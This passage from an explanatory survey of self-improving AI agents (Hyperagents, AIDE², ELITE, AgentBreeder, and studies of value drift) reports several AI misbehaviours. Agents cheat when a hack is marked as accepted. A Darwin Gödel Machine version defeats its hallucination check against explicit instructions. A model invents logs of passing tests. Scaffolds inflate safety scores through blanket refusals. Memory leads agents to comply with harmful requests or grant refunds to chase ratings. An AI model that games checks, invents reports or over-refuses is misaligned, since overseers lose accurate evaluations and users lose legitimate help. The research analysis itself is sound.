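Vaid also tested a possible remedy, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat. After the warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted. This matters for archives because the outer loop usually scores an attempt before anyone has checked how the agent passed.

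## Hyperagents: the part that makes successors can be rewritten

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own tools, but not the step that diagnoses its failures and proposes changes. *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised that November) moves this step into code that the agents can edit. Zhang and colleagues wanted a system that also works outside programming, where getting better at a task, such as writing poetry, doesn't make an agent better at editing code.

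### Two agents in one program

A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does tasks such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper. The meta agent edits hyperagents and may change the task agent, itself or both. If one version's meta agent starts checking old scores before each edit, that version's children inherit the practice and can use it when they make their own children.

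The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls the foundation model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of iterations left. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent has a shell and an editing tool, which already includes the `str_replace` command that the Darwin Gödel Machine had to discover.

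The change to the loop is small, where *a* is the chosen parent:

```
Darwin Gödel Machine:   instruction = diagnose(a)        (fixed step)
                        child = a.modify(a, instruction)

Hyperagents:            child = a.modify(a, archive)
```

The meta agent can read the whole archive, including other branches' code and scores, so here too it can use results from one branch to improve another.

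### What stays fixed

In the main experiments, the agents cannot change the foundation model, the task data, the tests, the number of iterations or the rule for picking which agents produce successors. They can change almost everything else, including how they make successors, their prompts, memory and error handling, and the number of model calls. Each iteration has a time limit.

The rule for picking parents is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the sigmoid's midpoint is the average of the three highest scores in the archive instead of a fixed 0.5. Once scores are high, a fixed midpoint gives better agents hardly any advantage. For agents that score 0.8 and 0.9, the sigmoid gives 0.95 and 0.98 with a midpoint of 0.5, compared with 0.38 and 0.62 with a midpoint of 0.85.

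In a smaller trial, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents edit the rule for picking parents. The newest version in the archive picked the parents, and each parent edited a copy of itself as usual. The first version picked at random. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote rules that added a bonus to the scores of versions with few children, which is a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound). Some later rules also explored more widely when progress stalled.

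The average score over two kinds of task rose from 0.030 to 0.491 when agents could edit the selection rule. It reached 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of the differences between these three final scores is statistically significant, so the trial shows that agents can write a workable rule, but not that their rule is better than random selection.

The editable rule also lets the newest version decide which other versions reproduce, whatever its own score. It loses this role when the next version enters the archive, but its children may inherit its rule. The tests stayed fixed in this trial too.

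### Results over five runs

One search aimed to improve agents at two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The robot's task was to walk forward during the search, but to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The obvious reward function, based on height, teaches the robot to stand tall and scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, and the agents that the full system produced almost always wrote reward functions that led to jumping.

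| System, after 100 iterations | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| First meta agent writes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The main figures for the three systems are medians over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. With so few runs, the method used to compute these intervals gives the full range from the worst run to the best.

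The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much the agents learned about judging papers, because the first agent scored zero due to its answer format. Giving readable answers would have been enough to score about 0.5, because one later version that accepted 99% of papers was right about 49% of them. The agents' judgement therefore improved by closer to 20 points than to 70. A reviewing agent that people had designed for an earlier system, the AI Scientist-v2, scored 0.630.

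The formatting problem also affects the comparison with the variants. When the first meta agent wrote every edit, the best of five runs reached only 0.130 on paper review, so this meta agent mostly failed to fix the format. The test procedure made that harder, because a child that failed a short first test in either kind of task got zero for all the remaining tasks in both. An edit that repaired the reviews but broke the reward code therefore scored almost nothing. In the variant without an archive, each child replaced its parent even if it was worse, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's own test without an archive. One run of this variant reached 0.560, but at least three stayed at zero.

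Self-editing matters more in Hyperagents than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a fixed editor achieved nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. In Hyperagents, a fixed editor achieved about half of the gain on robot rewards and none of the median gain on paper review. One likely reason is that the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed editor received a diagnosis from o1, while the first meta agent in Hyperagents has to work out for itself what to change.

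On programming tasks, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a slightly larger gain than the older system's, even though they had no diagnosis step designed for coding.

The logs show that several meta agents added tools to themselves for recording scores across versions or storing notes for later edits. According to one set of notes, version 55 was accurate but too harsh, and version 64 was better balanced. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, which the notes attribute to an overcorrection in version 65. The notes propose explicit criteria for rejection as a fix.

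### Measuring the maker with imp@k

A higher task score does not show that the meta agent has improved, since a poor editor can produce a good task agent by luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade estimate has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues address this with a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They take a meta agent M and a starting task agent A, and let M make up to k new task agents from A and its descendants:

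```
imp@k(M, A) = test score of the best new task agent − test score of A
```

A separate set of validation tasks determines which new agent counts as the best. The meta agent M stays the same throughout, so if two meta agents start from the same A, a difference in their results reflects how well they make task agents. The measure does not cover how well M makes other meta agents, and a claim of accelerating self-improvement would need that evidence. It also treats a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 as equal to one from 0.7 to 0.8, though the second is usually harder to achieve.

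### Moving the maker to a new task

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a meta agent's skill is general by moving hyperagents from the paper and robot runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The grader has to give each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points and match human experts' grades.

They took one version from each of the five runs, chosen for its descendants' improvement instead of its own score. Where D is the set of a version's descendants, and d is the number of edits between the version and a given descendant, the growth score is

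```
growth = (1/|D|) · Σ (descendant's score − version's score) × 0.6^d
```

In an invented example, a version scores 0.40, its two children score 0.50 and 0.30, and the better child has a child that scores 0.60. The version's growth score is (0.10 × 0.6 − 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3, or 0.024. The discount reduces the credit for distant descendants because their success depends more on later edits. Unlike the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate, the growth score gives a version no credit for already scoring well.

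Each chosen version then had 50 iterations to produce a better mathematics grader. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues transferred only the version's task agent or only its meta agent, and used the first hyperagent's code for the other part. To do this, they removed all the edits to that other part from the version's lineage.

| What moved | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
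| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Every run with a transferred meta agent beat every run with only the original one, apart from one run that reached 0.56. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to papers and robots had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task.

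Here too, the first agent scored zero because of its format, so part of the 0.62 comes from producing readable answers. Transfer also seems to speed up early progress more than it raises the final score. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. In another test, a transferred meta agent began with a working grader that people had designed, and the best result raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. That gain is much smaller, and none of it comes from fixing the initial formatting failure.

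When only the meta agent is transferred, the edits that made the old version good at reviewing papers and designing rewards are not included, so they can't explain the difference. The foundation model's weights can't explain it either, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes the edits with or without the transfer. The transfer carries over the code that determines how the meta agent works, including any prompts and tools it has acquired. Zhang and colleagues credit features such as score tracking and memory, though they did not remove these one at a time to check.

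The experiment also splits one version into two programs that each continue part of it. If only the meta agent moves, the resulting mathematics grader's task code descends from the first agent, while the program that edited that code comes from a version developed on papers and robots. Someone who traced only the task code would miss this connection and any tendency that shows up only in editing, such as removing limits to simplify the code, as STOP's improvers did.

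### AIDE²: one agent rewrites another

In AIDE², the editor and the agent it edits are separate programs. The company Weco released the first AIDE² results in July 2026 and a full paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, in September. These research agents take a program and a measure of its quality, then try changes to the program until a fixed budget runs out. Weco began with a simple research agent called AIDE₀. Weco's production agent, which the paper calls AIDE-human, rewrote AIDE₀. Engineers had developed AIDE-human over two years.

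AIDE-human proposed 99 rewrites in eight days. Seven set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human itself scored 0.749. The outer loop always edits the version with the best grade, so all the parents lie on one lineage, as in SICA. The agents see public scores while they work but are graded on hidden ones, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor its solutions to the scores that determine whether it continues.

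Robeyns and colleagues say that Meta Agent Search is "not self-improving" because one agent does the tasks and a separate one improves it. By this standard, the main run of AIDE² is not self-improving either, since AIDE-human wrote every proposal and nothing edited AIDE-human. The term fits only if we count both agents as one system, or as one family because they share the same basic design.

Weco also tested whether a rewritten agent could take over as editor, which the paper calls an ignition test. The outer loop used either AIDE-human or AIDE₄₇, the fifth of the seven improved versions, and both began by editing AIDE₄₇. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.782 with AIDE-human and 0.780 with AIDE₄₇. Grades approached their final level after about 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and about 40 with AIDE-human, but Weco considers three runs too few to conclude anything.

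Like imp@50, the ignition test compares two fixed editors from the same starting point. The transferred hyperagents showed a clear advantage and AIDE₄₇ did not, but the hyperagents were compared with a meta agent that had a one-sentence instruction, while AIDE₄₇ was compared with a product of two years' engineering.

Weco's rating of its own work reflects the uncertain result. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language overview of the field, reports that the company claims only Level 1 on its own scale of self-improvement, where self-improvement is better value than development by people. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget.

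The rule for selecting versions was fixed, but in one edit a version changed part of the procedure that graded it. A scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent, AIDE₈₅, includes a sensible patch that prevents this.

### Choosing changes without test scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without using any task scores. Each round starts with one current agent. The foundation model reads the agent's code, proposes seven improvements and writes each into a separate copy. It then compares the copies that pass basic checks, decides which of their changes are compatible, and rewrites those changes together in a single new agent. If this agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the current one.

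In one round, for example, one copy could read a command's complete output and another could report whether the command had failed, and the new agent could do both. STOP keeps only the best candidate, while ELITE keeps none whole but can keep parts of several.

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE and two archive systems three times each with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are average percentages of tasks solved on subsets of the benchmarks:

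| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 |

The two archive systems used SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and almost none of their improvement carried over to the other benchmarks. ELITE's improvement carried over better, and it ran no benchmark tasks during its search. A variant that tested the seven copies and kept the best-scoring one scored higher than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro (91.7%) but lower on the other two benchmarks. This was a single run, but it fits the suspicion that repeated selection by one benchmark favours changes that help mainly on that benchmark.

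The model's judgement is not enough. The basic checks, which people wrote, test whether the code compiles and loads, and the stricter ones also test whether the agent can call its tools and complete its main routine. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the final agents did worse than the first agent on all three benchmarks. The checks also cannot detect whether a working agent has become less capable. In one run, the score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted changes, but two of those changes lowered it, and ELITE could not detect the drops. It also could not have returned to an earlier version, because it keeps no archive, though Ren and colleagues suggest adding one.

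### Who edits, who changes and who selects

In their survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu and colleagues use the word "Improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The definition makes this sound like one thing, but these systems divide the work in different ways:

| System | Writes the edit | Receives the edit | Decides what continues |
|---|---|---|---|
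| Hyperagents, main experiments | The parent's meta agent | A copy of the parent, including its meta agent | A fixed rule based on scores |
| Hyperagents, editable selection | The parent's meta agent | A copy of the parent, including its meta agent | The newest version's rule, based on scores from fixed tests |
| AIDE², main run | AIDE-human | The best research agent so far | A fixed rule based on hidden scores |
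| ELITE | The foundation model | The current agent | The foundation model, subject to fixed checks |

The trial with editable selection comes closest to one agent that does everything. But even there, the newest version often picks a different version as the parent, and that parent writes the edit.

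## The hallucination experiment and AgentBreeder: what the score selects for

In most of the systems so far, the outer loop picks parents by how well they do their tasks. Two experiments with archives also concerned how agents tend to behave. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a kind of false reporting, and a search called AgentBreeder scored scaffolds on both skill and safety.

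### Invented test results

Zhang and colleagues noticed that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. One such log listed six tests as passed in 0.001 seconds, with an explanation of what each had verified, but no test had run. These logs become part of the conversation, and Sakana AI reports that the model later treated such a log as proof that its changes worked.

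To see if the system could fix this, Zhang and colleagues ran it for 150 iterations with a new score. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points on each:

- up to one point for a log without invented tool use
- up to one more, available only if the log was clean, for using tools in every call to the model

The final score was the average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2. Solving the tasks earned nothing.

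Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents results on one task will probably do so on others. This reasoning holds for frequent faults but not for rare ones. An agent that invented results on 20% of tasks, independently each time, would still complete three tasks without inventing any results about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents cheated more often when they could see it.

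### Versions 96 and 114

Version 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage first improved the agent's record of tool calls, so that invented calls were easier to detect, and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text. Such a remedy makes the agent more reliable by keeping the false report out of the conversation, but the foundation model's tendency to invent calls is unchanged because its weights are frozen.

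If each point is all or nothing, a score of 1.67 means two points on two tasks and one on the third. In that case, the check found no invented tool use on any task, and version 96 lost only one point, for a model call without a tool.

Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 only two edits after the first agent, but it still had the fault. Its last edit violated an explicit instruction and defeated the measurement by changing what the check could detect, so the rise in its score is not evidence of a change in its disposition.

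Both versions descend from the same first agent, and the archive kept both. One had largely stopped making false reports. The other got the top score because its false reports were no longer detected, so anyone who judged "the system" by that score would have concluded that the problem was completely solved and picked the wrong branch.

Sakana AI credits the archive's record of changes with exposing the cheat. A linear system that saved every edit would provide the same record. The tree's advantage was that version 96 was still available after the researchers rejected version 114.

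But branching may also have helped to produce the cheat. If the versions are numbered in order of creation, version 96 had the best score when version 114 appeared, so SICA's greedy rule would have edited version 96 next. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead created version 114 by editing a child of the first agent. A greedy search might still have found the same trick from version 96.

### Whether the perfect scorer could have children

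The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for picking parents excludes agents that score 1 or more, and 1 is a perfect score on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues kept this cutoff for the hallucination run but do not explain how they fitted the new scale to it. If they halved the scores, version 96 (0.83) could become a parent but version 114 (1.0) could not. If they used the scores unchanged, the rule excluded both versions and every other agent that averaged at least one point per task.

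Under both readings, the published rule prevents version 114 from passing on its trick. Zhang and colleagues released the model logs from their experiments, so someone could check whether version 114 had any children.

This protection was a coincidence, because the rule uses only the score, not how the agent got it. If the trick had produced 1.67 instead of 2.0, version 114 would have had the same standing as version 96.

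### AgentBreeder's two objectives

In the hallucination run, an agent could score well without being good at coding. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) scored skill and safety separately. Its scaffolds are Python programs that coordinate several calls to GPT-4o mini, for example as a panel of experts with a moderator. A meta agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes new scaffolds. As in Meta Agent Search, the meta agent never changes.

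The search begins with seven scaffolds designed by people and adds ten in each of 20 generations. Each generation has four steps:

1. The outer loop tests the new scaffolds for skill and safety.
2. It groups all the scaffolds so far by the similarity of their names and code.
3. Within each group, it finds the scaffolds that no other member beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. These form the group's Pareto front.
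4. It draws parents from the fronts, and the meta agent either changes one parent or combines two.

Suppose a group has three scaffolds. The first scores 80 for skill and 40 for safety, the second 70 and 60, and the third 65 and 50 (the numbers are invented). The second beats the third on both objectives, so the third is not on the front. The first two are both on the front because the first has the higher skill score and the second has the higher safety score. The outer loop therefore doesn't need a fixed weighting of skill against safety.

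Rosser and Foerster also wrote the instructions for changing a scaffold. Seven of the 25 concern safety, including one to add an agent for ethical oversight. Safer scaffolds could therefore come from these instructions as well as from selection.

The safety test used harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. An AI judge assessed each answer with yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Rosser and Foerster ran the search once with each of three skill benchmarks, for about $600 in total.

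### What the 79.4% gain consists of

The paper reports an average safety gain of 79.4% while "maintaining or improving capability scores". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites the figure as evidence that the design of a scaffold is a safety variable in its own right. It compares the scaffold that Rosser and Foerster chose from each run with the safest of the seven original scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Skill | Best original skill | Safety | Helpfulness |
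|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest original | | | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| Chosen from the DROP run | 62.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Chosen from the MMLU run | 84.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Chosen from the GPQA run | 36.8 | 32.4 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The three chosen scaffolds average 73.2 on safety, which is 79.4% higher than 40.8. The gains in the first two runs are far too large to be due to chance, but the confidence intervals overlap in the GPQA run.

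The claim about capability does not hold for the DROP run, where the chosen scaffold scored 16 points below the best original one. The most capable scaffold from that run scored 79.0 on DROP but only 46.4 on safety. The small capability gains on MMLU and GPQA are within the margin of error.

The baseline is also uncertain. In a separate experiment with a larger test sample, one of the original scaffolds scored 55.6 on safety, compared with the 40.8 used here. With 55.6 as the baseline, the average gain would be about 32%.

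The highest safety score, 95.2, came from a scaffold in the GPQA run that Rosser and Foerster did not choose. It scored only 49.6 on helpfulness, which they measured with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. They found that scaffolds could raise their safety scores by answering "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to anything outside their domain, and they excluded such scaffolds when they picked the best from each run.

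Adding skill, safety and helpfulness gives 176.0 for the refusing scaffold and 172.8 for the chosen one, so someone had to decide that the refusing scaffold's low helpfulness disqualified it. That decision came too late to affect the search, which picked parents using only skill and safety. Barring ties, the scaffold with the highest score on either measure is always on its group's front, and so is a possible parent. A high safety score could therefore let a scaffold that refused nearly everything keep producing successors. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an agent that cheated its way to a perfect score could not become a parent.

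### Safety when nobody scores it

Rosser and Foerster also ran the search with skill as the only objective. The three resulting scaffolds scored 39.4, 58.0 and 43.8 on safety, compared with 31.2, 17.8 and 55.6 for three of the original scaffolds. They conclude that ignoring safety does not strongly favour safe or unsafe behaviour. That is plausible, but the individual safety scores still vary by tens of points.

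Three scaffolds from Meta Agent Search, which also ignores safety, scored 57.0, 76.4 and 61.0 on the same test. All three scored higher than the scaffold that AgentBreeder chose from its GPQA run with safety as an objective. Rosser and Foerster do not report helpfulness for these scaffolds, so needless refusals may explain some of the high scores.

Other tests suggest that safety can decline as agents become more skilled. *SEABench* (2026) compares self-evolving agents with unevolved versions on hard tasks that require both skill and caution. The evolved agents completed more tasks in all but one of the combinations tested, but they had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the unevolved agents.

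### How far a scored disposition lasts

The hallucination run and AgentBreeder support the limited claim that selection can preserve a disposition that people score, to the extent that the score is accurate. Version 96 and the safer scaffolds are evidence that selection can preserve such a disposition, and version 114 and the refusing scaffold show why the claim has to depend on the score's accuracy.

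Requiring every parent to remain useful can make the score harder to exploit. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule in a search for scaffolds that resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. A version can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the first version's successes on each measure of usefulness. Versions that fall short stay in the archive as examples of what went wrong.

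The floor depends on the first version, not on the parent, so losses cannot build up along a lineage. If each child only had to keep 80% of its parent's successes, five edits could leave a descendant with a third as many successes as the first version.

Attacks succeeded against the first version 50.4% of the time. Three searches then made 128 attempts each to improve it, and all three applied the floor:

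| How the search picks parents | Successful attacks on the best version |
|---|---|
| Tree, parents from the Pareto front | 9.3% |
| Tree, parents at random | 19.1% |
| Line | 28.0% |

Against the last version on the line, 44.1% of attacks succeeded. Most of the improvement made by the best version had been lost, even though safety was measured throughout. Saving a copy of the best version would have prevented that loss, but the line would still have been well behind both trees. Each method was used for only one search, so luck may account for some of the differences.

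A good score is also weak evidence of how an agent will do in situations unlike the ones tested. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved agents to write code that works and withstands known exploits. One of its comparison runs followed the Darwin Gödel Machine and combined the two goals in a single score. On SecRepoBench, a benchmark for secure coding, that run raised security by 20 points on the tasks used for selection but did not improve it on tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. The paper's own system, which maintains versions with different balances between the two goals and stores general improvements separately from benchmark-specific ones, gained 36.6 points on the selection tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones. Even the better system therefore gained only a little over half as much on unfamiliar tasks, though these figures are rough because each set had only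 30 tasks.

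## Experiments that measure values across repeated self-edits

Selection can help preserve a disposition that an outer loop scores. Most dispositions are not scored, so whether they last depends largely on how the edits happen to affect them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 let AI systems revise themselves repeatedly and measured what changed. Most followed a single line of versions, and what they measured varied.

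A stated value is one written in an agent's prompt or self-description, such as an instruction to be honest. Behaviour is what the agent does when given a task. A safety score summarises behaviour on many test tasks as one number, often the share of harmful requests that the agent refuses or carries out. An agent can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt and still report a failed test as passed. Its safety score can also get worse while its willingness to do harm stays the same, because a more skilful agent succeeds at more harmful tasks.

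### Six models rewrite their own prompts

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on stated values. Six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each run started with an empty prompt. In each round, the model read its current prompt, wrote a draft, and held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It then either discarded the draft or adopted it in place of the old prompt, so each run produced a single sequence of prompts with no branches. The model could also end the run by declaring that no further change would help. The weights, tools and editing loop stayed fixed.

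Stroganov used three instructions. "Freedom" set no goal, "happiness" asked the model to make itself happier, and "improvement" asked for a better version and let the model decide what "better" meant. Stroganov ran each model three times under each instruction, for 54 runs in total. Each run was limited to 20 rounds, except for one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101.

Since all nine runs of a model start from the same empty prompt, we can treat them as nine branches from one root. These are the three happiness runs of Claude Opus 4.5:

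```
empty prompt ─┬─ 1 ─ 2 ─ 3
              ├─ 1 ─ 2
              └─ 1 ─ 2 ─ 3 ─ 4 ─ 5 ─ 6 ─ 7 ─ 8 ─ 9 ─ 10
```

The branches never split again, and no score decides which of them continue.

#### How far apart the branches ended

Stroganov searched each final prompt for words from 14 groups, such as honesty, safety, curiosity and playfulness. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups that both mention, divided by the number that at least one mentions. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and clarity, and another mentions honesty, curiosity, care and safety, they share two of five groups, so their overlap is 0.4.

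Final prompts written by the same model had an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for prompts written by different models. The difference is too large to be chance, but an overlap of 0.59 still means that branches from the same root ended with noticeably different sets of values. Some of this variation arose because the same-model pairs include runs with different instructions.

Prompt length probably also affects the results. The overlap was highest, at 0.77, for GPT-5.1, whose prompts ran to as many as 2,813 words and so had room to mention almost every group. It was lowest, at 0.28, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's happiness prompts, which were very short. One of them reads, in full, "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The word search is also crude. It counts "assistant" as a mention of helpfulness, and "harmony" as a mention of safety because it contains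 "harm".

Values also appeared and disappeared within runs. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped at least one of four core word groups (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version of its prompt had mentioned. The Claude models tended to lose words as they shortened their prompts, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro kept replacing old words with new ones.

For a closer reading, Stroganov had a language model split the first and last prompt of each run into single statements and name the value in each. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Stroganov concludes that a core of stated values persists, even through more than 100 edits. This conclusion is generous, because a value could be missing from four of a model's nine runs and still count as core, and only one run had more than 100 edits. For that run,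 the language model analyzed only the first and last prompts, not the 99 between them.

The values seem to come largely from the models themselves. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any prompt or editing loop, and each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than the other models' answers, though sometimes only slightly. In an archive where every version calls the same frozen foundation model, the shared weights may limit how much values differ between branches.

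#### Names and stopping points

| Model | Runs the model chose to end | Final happiness prompts that still name an AI, an assistant or the model | Drafts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 4% |

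Several models changed how they described themselves during the happiness runs. In one run, GPT-4o's early versions still included "As an AI", but all references to being an AI were gone by version 10. Gemini took on named characters. In its first run, it was the Gardener at versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, and other characters, such as the Weaver and the Prism, in between. Comparing only versions 5 and 20 would miss these changes.

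The count in the table is lenient. One Grok-4 run renamed the model "Lumen" in its first edit and ended with "an AI of serene joy", which still counts because it mentions an AI. A stricter count would require the model's own name, which Grok-4 and Opus each kept in two runs out of three. The count also uses only the text of the prompts, so it doesn't show how the edited models would answer if asked who they were.

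The instruction clearly mattered here, since Grok-4 kept its full name and branding in all three improvement runs. It also affected when models stopped editing. They ended 15 of the 18 freedom runs themselves, but only 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs. Opus usually stopped after one to three edits, often because its tests had shown no clear fault. Grok-4's improvement runs ended at versions 18 and 19 only because they hit a limit on text length.

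A model that stops editing its prompt early has little opportunity to drift. The two Claude models adopted 52 drafts in 18 runs, while GPT-4o adopted 243 in nine, so comparing their final prompts is a poor way to measure how much a single edit changes. In most archive systems the agents cannot stop early, because the outer loop decides how many edits to make.

#### Whether the answers changed

Stroganov also checked whether the edits in the improvement runs affected answers. In each of 76 comparisons across five models, a model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the prompt from before an edit and once with the prompt from after it. The same model then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which answer. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when Stroganov swapped the order of the answers.

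GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons, and Grok-4 had none in 12 of 20. GPT-5.1 preferred the pre-edit answer eight times and the post-edit answer three times, so its edits may have made it slightly worse.

Stroganov takes the GPT-4o result to mean that the prompt kept changing while the answers stayed much the same. But GPT-4o judged its own answers, and a judge that always favoured the first answer, for example, would produce the same result. Stroganov also compared only neighbouring versions, not the first with the last, and a hundred changes that are each too small to notice could still add up. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, not which was more honest or more cautious, so the study did not directly test whether behaviour stayed true to the stated values.

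### When memory makes an agent less cautious

Studies of safety scores are less reassuring. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined four ways an agent can change: retraining its own model, adding to its memory, making tools, and reorganising its workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

Two models were retrained for 200 steps on tasks they had generated themselves. Their scores on a safety test, given every 10 steps, fell gradually. Retraining changes a model's weights, which most archive systems leave unchanged.

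The memory route is closer to an edit of the scaffold. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests, so its willingness to comply increased much more than its output of working harmful code.

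Memory can also cause a sudden change. In a 100-round customer service simulation, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable through the test at round 50 but collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and had then started to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

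Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether memories of harmless tasks alone could cause such a decline. They used seven foundation models with fixed weights. In a simulated household, each agent built up memories from 269 harmless tasks, and every 20 steps the researchers tested it on 269 separate hazardous ones. They ran a similar experiment on websites, with a test every 10 steps. The agents soon carried out harmful tasks at a higher rate, and none returned to its starting rate.

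In another experiment, where the agents received a fixed set of memories, the failure rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which has 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest run of continuous learning used Qwen3-32B and lasted over 800 steps. Its failure rate on a different benchmark rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more failures in 657 cases. This small, slow rise is weaker evidence than the early rises in the shorter runs.

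Longer prompts alone did not cause the decline. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories from continuous learning with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful BrowserART tasks, compared with 51% when it had the memories. Memories of completed tasks describe how to proceed and contain few examples of when to refuse. Adding examples of refusals kept the rate of harmful actions down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

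Some of the increase reflects improved skill rather than a change in caution. Three annotators reviewed cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly. Those agents had looked safe earlier because they could not complete the task.

Shao and colleagues' result on the tool route is similarly ambiguous. They gave agents a harmless task that required a new tool, then a riskier task where the agents could reuse it. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But the experiment didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves, so it doesn't show that their dispositions drifted. It shows that they write insecure tools, which may reflect a lack of ability.

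### Tracing failures to self-edits

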